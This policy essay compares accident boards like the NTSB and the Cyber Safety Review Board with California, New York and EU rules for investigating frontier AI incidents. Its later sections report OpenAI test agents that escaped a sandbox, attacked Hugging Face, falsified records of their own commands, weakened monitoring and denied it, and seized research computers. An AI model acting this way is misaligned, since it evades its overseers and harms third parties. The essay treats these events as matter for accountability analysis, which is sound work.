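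Parties must also not disclose what the investigation finds without the NTSB's approval. Tesla clashed with the NTSB over this rule in 2018, after a Model X using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla published details that emphasised Huang's inattention, and the NTSB said it was unhappy. According to Fortune (2018), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the company would always release safety-critical data immediately, and called the NTSB "an advisory body". The NTSB removed Tesla as a party that April. Tesla maintained that it had withdrawn, but Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that it did so to pre-empt its removal.

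Musk was right that the NTSB does not regulate cars, and early warnings can save lives. But a company that chooses which facts to release can persuade the public that the driver was at fault long before investigators determine the cause. Tesla's removal ended its role in the fact-finding but did not stop the investigation.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

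The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how an Uber test car hit a woman. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, so avoiding the collision depended on the operator. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

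The NTSB decided that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warnings and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked what the operators were doing, although cameras recorded them. After Uber's failings, the NTSB listed the pedestrian, who had taken drugs and crossed away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department, which had not supervised the testing properly.

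Arizona imposed no special conditions on companies that tested with an operator in the car, and had not changed this by the time the NTSB finished its work. The NTSB also criticised the federal road-safety regulator, though its statement of cause did not mention the regulator. The regulator invited developers to submit safety assessments but neither required them nor evaluated those it received. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that the regulator make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them, but could not force it to do so.

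Quinn Emanuel's remit at Cruise excluded the safety of the cars, but the NTSB could trace the causes of the Uber crash from the driver to the company's management, the state and the federal government. If a law firm working for Uber had criticised Arizona and the regulator, readers might have suspected it of shifting the blame. The NTSB had no such motive, and it criticised both Uber and Arizona's transport department, which had been parties to the investigation.

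### The Microsoft intrusion

The Cyber Safety Review Board copied the NTSB's general idea but lacked its legal foundation and had no subpoena power. President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, and it began work in 2022. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023), its authority came from Biden's order and a section of the law that established the department. The Secretary of Homeland Security exempted the board from the law on federal advisory committees because its work was sensitive.

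The Cyber Safety Review Board's members were senior officials and outside security experts who served while holding other jobs. Twelve took part in its best-known investigation, into an intrusion at Microsoft. Eight represented federal agencies, and the other four included people from Verizon and a large bank. Members were meant to stand aside when they had a conflict of interest. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, which competes with Microsoft, did not take part in the Microsoft investigation.

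The government members also had conflicts of interest. Officials from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency sat on the board, and all three agencies gave it evidence about the intrusion. The board was much harder on Microsoft than on the government. That was probably fair, since Microsoft had made the main mistakes, but a public board investigating a company may also find it convenient to overlook the government's part in a failure.

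In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the credentials that open a mailbox. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra.

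The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the hackers should never have succeeded, and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. The board had also asked Google, Amazon and Oracle how they protected their systems, and found that other cloud providers had safeguards Microsoft lacked. Microsoft's own investigators would have struggled to make that comparison, because competitors had little reason to share details of their security with Microsoft.

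The board also found that Microsoft had left the public with a false impression. On 6 September 2023 the company announced that it had finished its technical investigation and that the hackers had most probably found the key in a "crash dump", a snapshot that a computer saves when software fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence that any crash dump had contained the key. It admitted this to the board in November but left the announcement unchanged.

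Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". When the board asked how it planned to correct them, Microsoft replied that describing its plans would reveal legally privileged information. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions and eight days before the date of the board's report. The errors mattered to Microsoft's customers, who for six months had reason to think the company knew how hackers had got the key. Without knowing that, Microsoft could not be sure it had closed the gap the hackers used.

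Microsoft had also warned some victims badly. Congressman Don Bacon thought its email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he learned from the FBI a month later that hackers had been in his account. OpenAI's warning after the Medicare breach in Australia was little better. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August 2026 and sent its findings to a general government inbox on 10 September.

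The Microsoft investigation shows that a board can achieve a lot without subpoenas, at least when a company cooperates. The board thanked Microsoft for its "full cooperation", much as METR's investigators thanked OpenAI. Microsoft had a strong reason to help because it sells a great deal of software to the US government. A company with fewer government contracts might have refused. Even a subpoena would not have answered the main question, how the hackers stole the key, because Microsoft did not have the logs that could have shown it.

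Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. This is good evidence that the board had its facts right, though Microsoft also had much to gain from sounding contrite.

### The dismissal of the board

In January 2025, just after Donald Trump returned to office, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) quotes the memo, which gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and invited former members to reapply. The order covered every committee, so it is unclear whether anyone was targeting the cyber review board in particular.

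The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms companies. In a letter that month, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) complained about the effect of the dismissals on the investigation. According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to start from scratch.

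The blog post *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), by someone who had worked with two of the department's other committees, predicted that the new ones would tell the administration what it wanted to hear. Nobody has been able to test this on the Cyber Safety Review Board, because the department had still not re-established it by 20 November 2026. Deputy secretary Troy Edgar had told senators in February 2025 that the department would do so "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, published on that November date, Rosenzweig (2026) wrote that the public never got an independent review of the Salt Typhoon attack. Microsoft's email service had just failed for nearly a day, and the company had blamed a configuration problem. Rosenzweig thought such explanations were self-serving, though possibly accurate, and wanted an independent body to check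 them.

The table compares how the two boards divided the six powers.

| Power | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Starting it | The NTSB | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Appointing investigators | The NTSB chooses its staff, and the president nominates the board members | The Secretary |
| Setting scope | The NTSB | The Secretary in outline, and the board in detail |
| Obtaining evidence | The NTSB, by subpoena if necessary | The board, if companies cooperated |
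| Controlling publication | The NTSB | The board and the department |
| Paying | Congress | The department |

Both arrangements count as independent commissioning when the subject is a private company. But if the Cyber Safety Review Board had investigated a failure at the Department of Homeland Security, the Secretary would have been in the same position as a British minister. The criteria for choosing cases were also vague. Biden's order required the board to review any "significant cyber incident", which Lawfare criticised as insufficient guidance. A Secretary who wanted to spare a company could have found another incident for the board to examine.

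A president cannot abolish the NTSB with a memo, because Congress created it by law. Its members are less secure, and in May 2025 Trump removed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown. The agency and its investigations continued, but members who know the president may dismiss them have a reason to avoid embarrassing the administration. That pressure matters most when a government agency is among the possible causes of an accident, and much less when the only suspect is a company without ties to the White House. A bill now before Congress would create an investigation board for AI-driven hacks by statute and give it subpoena power, Johnson reports.

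### When a public board clears somebody

The Uber and Microsoft reports were both critical, so readers might have believed them no matter who commissioned them. The NTSB did find that the emergency services in Tempe had responded properly and that the Volvo had no mechanical faults. But the public suspected Uber and its operator, so these findings are a poor test of whether people believe an exoneration.

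The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is legally independent, but its investigation of TWA Flight 800 did not persuade everyone. The plane exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, and some people came to believe that a US Navy missile had hit it. After four years the NTSB concluded that the fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. Believers in the missile theory did not give it up. In 2013 a group that included former members of the investigation asked the NTSB to reopen the case, and it refused the following year. The theory's persistence, however, is little evidence of how many people believe it.

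More recently, the NTSB cleared a technology company's product of blame for a fatal crash. Two men died when a Tesla crashed in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, and a local police official told reporters that nobody had been in the driver's seat. Many people assumed that Autopilot had been driving. The NTSB found that the driver had been in his seat, and blamed the crash on his speed and the alcohol and sedating medicine in his system. Critics would have found it hard to accuse the NTSB of favouring Tesla, because the agency had removed the company from one investigation three years before the crash and had criticised Autopilot in several reports.

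A permanent board has an advantage over a temporary inquiry because readers can judge it by its earlier work. Suppose a reader is 60 per cent sure that a board is free from influence. She thinks a free board would find fault in 70 per cent of cases, and a captured board, which sometimes criticises for tactical reasons, in 50 per cent. If she then reads five critical reports, each one multiplies the odds that the board is free by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and she ends up 89 per cent sure. A sixth report that clears a company lowers this only to 83 per cent. If the report clearing the company had been the first she read, as it would be from a temporary inquiry, she would be only 47 per cent sure.

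The calculation assumes that the board's members stay the same. If a president replaces them, the reader has to begin again with the new ones, which is another drawback of dismissing a board that has earned a reputation. The calculation also assumes that the reader has no strong opinion about the case. The NTSB had an excellent record when it reported on Flight 800, but people who were certain they had seen a missile were not going to defer to it.

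A general survey of trust in the NTSB could not show whether people believe its exonerations, because respondents might be thinking of its critical reports. Crest's surveys of British inquiries have the same limitation.

### Slow work and borrowed expertise

The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, and Uber resumed testing in December 2018, 11 months before the report came out. The delay did less harm than it might have, because others acted before the report was finished. Uber put a second operator back in its cars, and Pennsylvania issued new guidance on testing within four months of the crash, partly in response to it. The NTSB had also published a short preliminary report after about two months. But Arizona still let other companies test in the way Uber had.

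The Cyber Safety Review Board took about seven months to complete its review of Microsoft. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack five weeks after taking responsibility for it. An AI developer may release several models in 20 months, so by the time a board explained a failure, the company might have retired the model that caused it. This is a serious objection to relying only on a final report, but a weaker one to having a board, since a board could publish the basic facts early and take longer over the causes.

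Dependence on company staff is harder to avoid. The NTSB divides its fact-finding among small groups of specialists. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the group that examined operations in the Tempe case had two members, an NTSB investigator and Uber's head of system safety. Much of the evidence about what the software had done also came from Uber's systems. An engineer in that position can help the company without falsifying anything, by explaining an ambiguous record in the most favourable way to an investigator who may not know enough to disagree.

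The NTSB concluded that Uber's safety culture was inadequate, so the company's participation in the investigation evidently did not protect it from the main criticism. Nobody can say whether it softened smaller ones. Excluding Uber might have made the report look more independent but also made it less accurate. A better safeguard is to publish companies' proposed findings next to the NTSB's own, as the NTSB often does in its public files, so that readers can see which proposals it did not adopt.

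Bereaved families cannot join the investigation as parties. A party must have technical expertise to offer and cannot be represented by someone who also acts for claimants. The rule keeps litigation out of the fact-finding, but it also excludes the people the company may have harmed, while the company itself helps establish the facts.

### Findings without blame

The NTSB does not decide who is legally at fault. People who sue for damages over an accident cannot use any part of its report in court, though they can try to prove the same facts with other evidence. This rule is meant to make people more willing to talk to investigators. An engineer who admits a mistake to them is less likely to make the company lose a lawsuit, and the company has less reason to send every question to its lawyers first. Attorney-client privilege also encourages candour, but by keeping findings secret, whereas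 the NTSB publishes its findings and the law limits how they can be used.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but it criticised Uber severely. Bruce Landsberg, then its vice-chairman, added a statement that the crash was "not an accident", because anyone could have predicted it. He criticised the operator, the pedestrian, Uber and the federal regulator, and acknowledged that some readers might accuse him of blaming the victim. Most people would call that assigning blame, even if the law does not. Since Sulitzeanu-Kenan's readers responded to criticism in a verdict and not to any legal consequences, a report that assigns no legal blame could be just as credible to them as the judge's critical one.

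It may not satisfy them, however. If he is right that people want an inquiry to confirm who was responsible, they will look at the order in which the NTSB lists causes. The Tempe report listed the operator first and the company second. Prosecutors had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Someone who thought Uber's managers were most to blame could accept every fact in the report and still feel that an employee had been punished in their place.

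The Cyber Safety Review Board did not rule on liability either, or single out any individual manager at Microsoft. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that some observers still saw the board as one of the few bright spots in the government's cybersecurity work. But security specialists read such reports mainly to learn how to stop the next intrusion. A family that has lost someone may also want a court to hold a person or company responsible, so it needs a prosecution or lawsuit as well as a board.

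## Who can order an investigation of a frontier AI company

METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them in. If it had refused, California's AI law would not have let the state send investigators instead, and New York's was not yet in force. Both laws create a duty to notify, which requires developers to report certain incidents to an authority. A power to inquire goes further. It lets the authority demand evidence and check whether the company's account is true and complete. The European Union has created such a power for the most capable AI models. By early December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had used it to question OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened formal proceedings against either.

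### What developers must report

Under *California SB 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- somebody accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or injury;
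- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

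The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage, so the only remaining ground is deception. The agents falsified records of their own commands, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But the deception must also have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. The cases OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents weakened its monitoring and one then denied it, seem closer to what the legislature had in mind.

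A report needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report but has no power under the law to demand documents, question staff or examine a model. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out company names.

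SB 53 could also affect companies' own incident reports. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they spoke reasonably and in good faith. Brookings notes that California's attorney general can seek civil penalties. A company might therefore break the law by inventing a reassuring explanation for a dangerous failure, but probably not by leaving its executives out of the report.

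According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 would have required developers to undergo yearly audits by outsiders. The final law requires large developers only to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), amendments signed in March brought some of the act's key definitions into line with California's. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, explains that this period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

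A short reporting deadline would have made little difference in July. OpenAI took public responsibility within about two days of tracing the attack to its own agents, and a deadline does not help before a company recognises that an incident is its own.

New York's reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations, and Davis Polk expects it to enforce parts of the law itself, so it may do more than receive reports. How far it can investigate a particular incident will probably depend on the rules it writes. The attorney general can also enforce the law, but IRMI points out that private parties cannot sue under it. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on the state to act.

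In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It is debatable whether stealing a company's private code counts as serious harm to property.

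The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, specifies when companies must report incidents and what the reports should cover. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), signatories must make a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. A final report is due within 60 days after that. The code calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, far more than California's short and plain statement. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

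| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Power to inquire | None beyond reviewing reports | Depends largely on rules still to come | Can demand documents and examine models |
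| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary | Yearly report | No duty to publish findings |

Other officials can investigate under laws that aren't specific to AI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. But prosecutors collect evidence to decide whether to bring a case. If they decide against it, the public may never see what they found.

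### The European Commission's powers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer, and fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the law, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

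Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access may include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make a company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far less access.

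Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether that person shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but cannot choose one. But the people who know most about investigating frontier models usually learned it through agreements with the companies that build them. METR and Apollo Research both have such agreements with OpenAI. The Commission must weigh these ties but may still appoint people who have them, and it will probably need that flexibility.

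Some of these people already advise the AI Office. Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, sits on the office's scientific panel of 60 experts. The European Commission publishes the members' names and declarations of interest. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Under Article 90, it can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Its members, who are outside the Commission, can therefore press for an investigation but cannot start one.

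The Commission therefore controls an investigation's start, appointments and scope, and much of its evidence. The procedure is weakest on publication because the regulation does not require the Commission to publish what it finds, although it explains at length how the Commission should protect business secrets and when it may override a company's confidentiality claim.

This matters most if the Commission clears a company. The Commission would close the proceedings with a formal decision, and readers might learn little more from it than that the case was over. If Sulitzeanu-Kenan is right, readers are least inclined to believe a verdict that exonerates, and here they might not have the evidence that could change their minds. The proceedings also exist to establish whether a company broke the law, and a decision on that question could leave out why its agents had attacked anybody.

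### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex (2026). It was also working on the hacking incidents with the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

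When a company hands over documents voluntarily, it chooses which ones. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could only ask OpenAI for more documents, whereas the Commission could require OpenAI to provide them.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests. The fine could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

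But the Commission may first have to show that the law applies. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service, though the Act does cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI was testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face, and never meant to release the one that ran most of the agents. The think tank CEP interpreted the exclusion as covering this kind of testing in its August paper, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*.

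One objection to that reading is that OpenAI already sold GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 per cent of the agents, so it is hard to describe all the activity as testing before release. Article 55 also requires developers to address risks from a model's "development", which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might amount to placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

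The exception for real-world testing seems a weaker argument. OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox, and it would be odd to call an unplanned escape a real-world test. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute has a point when he argues that the law should not leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating outside its sandbox. It makes no difference to the victim whether the agent that broke in was a product or an experiment. Lagodinsky thinks the EU would have to update the Act if the exclusion turned out to be broad enough to cover such agents.

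Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the 2026 regulation allows urgent measures to keep a model off the market before proceedings begin. The Irish lawyer Barry Scannell therefore understated the AI Office's powers when he told MLex that it cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. These market restrictions would still have done little about a model that was never on sale.

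Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, months after it happened. In November, Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI. None of the laws in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner, because developers report to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels. If an American company's agent enters another country's systems, that country may need its own legal means of obtaining the evidence, or an agreement with a government that has them.

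### Proposals for stronger investigations

METR's proposal, which The Decoder describes, is mostly about what investigators should be able to find out. Companies would keep a systematic log of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. METR had counted 44 incidents across the major developers in its May risk report, so it was designing a procedure for a recurring problem.

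Investigators should describe what an agent did and look for the cause. They would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. They would also ask whether the agent would have gone further in different circumstances.

To answer such questions, METR wants outsiders to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
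- see complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked;
- interview staff;
- use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents.

For the most thorough investigations, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without part of its training data and see whether the behaviour changes. These tests come closest to an experiment on the cause, but the retraining could be very expensive. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower early one to give the public the basic facts.

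By this standard, the Hugging Face investigation was an early one. It established much about what the agents had done and why, but OpenAI's terms excluded their training from the investigation. METR's proposal would not by itself change who sets such terms. A company could adopt every technical recommendation and still decide which incidents were serious enough to investigate.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would take some decisions away from companies. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. If evaluators had a legal right to be there, a company could not remove them after a harsh report. But if each company picked its own evaluators from an approved list, they would still have a reason to please the company.

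Evaluators inside a laboratory might notice an incident early, but a board is better placed to investigate afterwards, partly because the evaluators may have missed something. The bill before Congress would create such a board, but only for AI-driven hacks. The board might be unable to investigate an agent that gave dangerous medical advice or sabotaged its developer's research, since neither is obviously a hack.

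### Objections to a public investigator

Security is the most serious objection. A government that copied a company's model weights would give thieves another place to steal them from. Investigators can avoid most of this risk by working on the company's own machines, as the EU's rules allow. Attackers could also learn from an investigation report how an agent had broken in. Investigators can reduce that risk by waiting to publish until the victims have fixed the weakness, as security researchers usually do.

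Trade secrets are harder, because the details that would explain an agent's behaviour may be the ones a rival most wants. A company will sometimes be right to object to disclosure, but it need not be the one to decide whether its own objection is valid. The EU's rules let the Commission require a company to give a reason for each claim of secrecy and a short public description of anything it removes. If the company does not answer, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. SB 53 has a milder rule, which requires developers to describe and justify any redactions in the safety documents they publish.

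Governments may also lack the staff to investigate. The Next Web reported that the EU unit with the new enforcement powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Even the much larger NTSB has to borrow experts from the companies it investigates. A small office can investigate one or two serious incidents at a time, but it could not have investigated closely all 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October. It would have to choose which cases to investigate, and a company's critics would examine that choice as closely as British campaigners examine a minister's.

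David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The complaint is that established companies welcome rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. METR staff already work inside Anthropic, so a law requiring evaluators would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a newcomer. This criticism is fair of some licensing schemes, but less so of a board that only investigates failures, because such a board doesn't license anyone or set standards that newcomers must meet.

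Capture can also mean that officials come to see things as the industry does. This can happen to a board, and to a regulator that investigates incidents it was supposed to prevent. If the AI Office had accepted a developer's safety plans before a failure, it would have to examine its own judgement as part of the investigation. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation for this reason, and the EU has not made the same separation for AI.

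Governments use AI too. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Secrecy about such work can be reasonable, but if a model caused a disaster while a government was using it, that government might have as much to hide as the developer. A public investigator would then have the same problem as a British inquiry, because the government that ordered the investigation could also be a subject of it.

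### Rerunning the Hugging Face investigation

Suppose that in July 2026 the United States had a public commissioner for AI incidents, with the access to models that EU law allows and the same control over reports that the NTSB has over its own. The commissioner had never regulated OpenAI and belonged to a permanent board that Congress had created.

The commissioner could have started work on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an unidentified agent had attacked it. Asking each large developer whether the agent was theirs might have led OpenAI to check its own systems a few days sooner, though this would not have stopped the attack, which had already ended. The commissioner could also have ordered logs to be preserved earlier, since the outside investigators did not agree terms until 29 July. The commissioner could have stepped in after the alert on 27 June only if OpenAI had reported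 a near miss that its own staff did not think serious enough to halt the test.

The commissioner might well have appointed the same three investigators, since few people were better qualified. They would no longer have depended on OpenAI to invite them back for this investigation. But METR would still have wanted access to OpenAI for its other work, so staff borrowed from METR would still have faced some of the pressure the investigators described in their fifth footnote. Permanent staff who never needed a company's invitation would be better protected, if the board could afford to hire them. The board would also have needed people used to questioning executives, which is a different skill from reading transcripts.

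The scope of the investigation would have changed most. The commissioner could have examined 70 days, from the first message between agents on 12 May until OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, rather than the 18 days OpenAI allowed. The investigators could then have asked why staff let the test continue in June, and how the agents took over some of OpenAI's research computers after the attack. If they had found out about the German wiki and the Medicare portal, they could have investigated the same behaviour there. They could also have studied the training, where OpenAI's account suggests much of the trouble began.

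With a subpoena, the commissioner could have obtained the emails in which employees warned executives about poor monitoring, and questioned the people who sent and received them. OpenAI might still have withheld some documents as legally privileged, possibly including the work CrowdStrike did for its lawyers.

The commissioner could also have ordered OpenAI to make the encrypted research model available to investigators, who could then have given it easier tasks or different instructions to see whether it still misbehaved. This would have been the best way to test competing explanations, but also the most dangerous part of the investigation, because the model had already escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI thought secure. If it had escaped again, the commissioner's decision to run the tests would itself have needed investigation.

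No legal power could have recovered the logs that OpenAI did not have, or undone the agents' tampering with their own records. Most of the remaining evidence would still have come from OpenAI's computers, and its engineers would have explained what it meant. The commissioner could have checked it against records that Hugging Face and Modal held, which OpenAI could not have edited. Those records would also have needed some care, because the agents had taken full control of at least one of Hugging Face's machines.

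The investigators also needed AI. If a person needed one working day to read each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, ten people would have taken about six months, and the longer period would have produced many more transcripts. The commissioner could have used models from two developers and had people read the transcripts on which the models disagreed. Because both models could make the same mistake, people would also have had to check a random sample.

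Such a sample can be used to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. If people checked 100 randomly chosen summaries and found no serious mistakes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all the summaries had one (because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 1,300 transcripts, nearly 40 summaries could still be seriously wrong, and one of those might concern the most important agent. But readers would know roughly how much to rely on the AI's work, which the August investigators could not tell them.

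OpenAI could have asked the commissioner to remove trade secrets from the finished report, but could not have made that decision itself. A commissioner would probably have published more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI allowed in August, and could have listed each omission with a reason. Any sensible arrangement would have kept secret some facts about the training and the weaknesses the agents had exploited. OpenAI's comments on the draft could have appeared beside the report, so readers could see what it had asked the investigators to change.

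Congress could have paid for the investigation directly or charged developers a levy. New York has chosen to charge large developers a share of its office's costs, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Under a compulsory levy, OpenAI would have helped to pay for its own investigation but could not have withheld the money from investigators it disliked. The commissioner would also have needed to buy computing power for the AI analysis. OpenAI gave METR's team this computing power for free in August. If the board had bought it from OpenAI, it should have settled the usage limits before the investigation began, so that OpenAI could not decide halfway through how much evidence the investigators could read.
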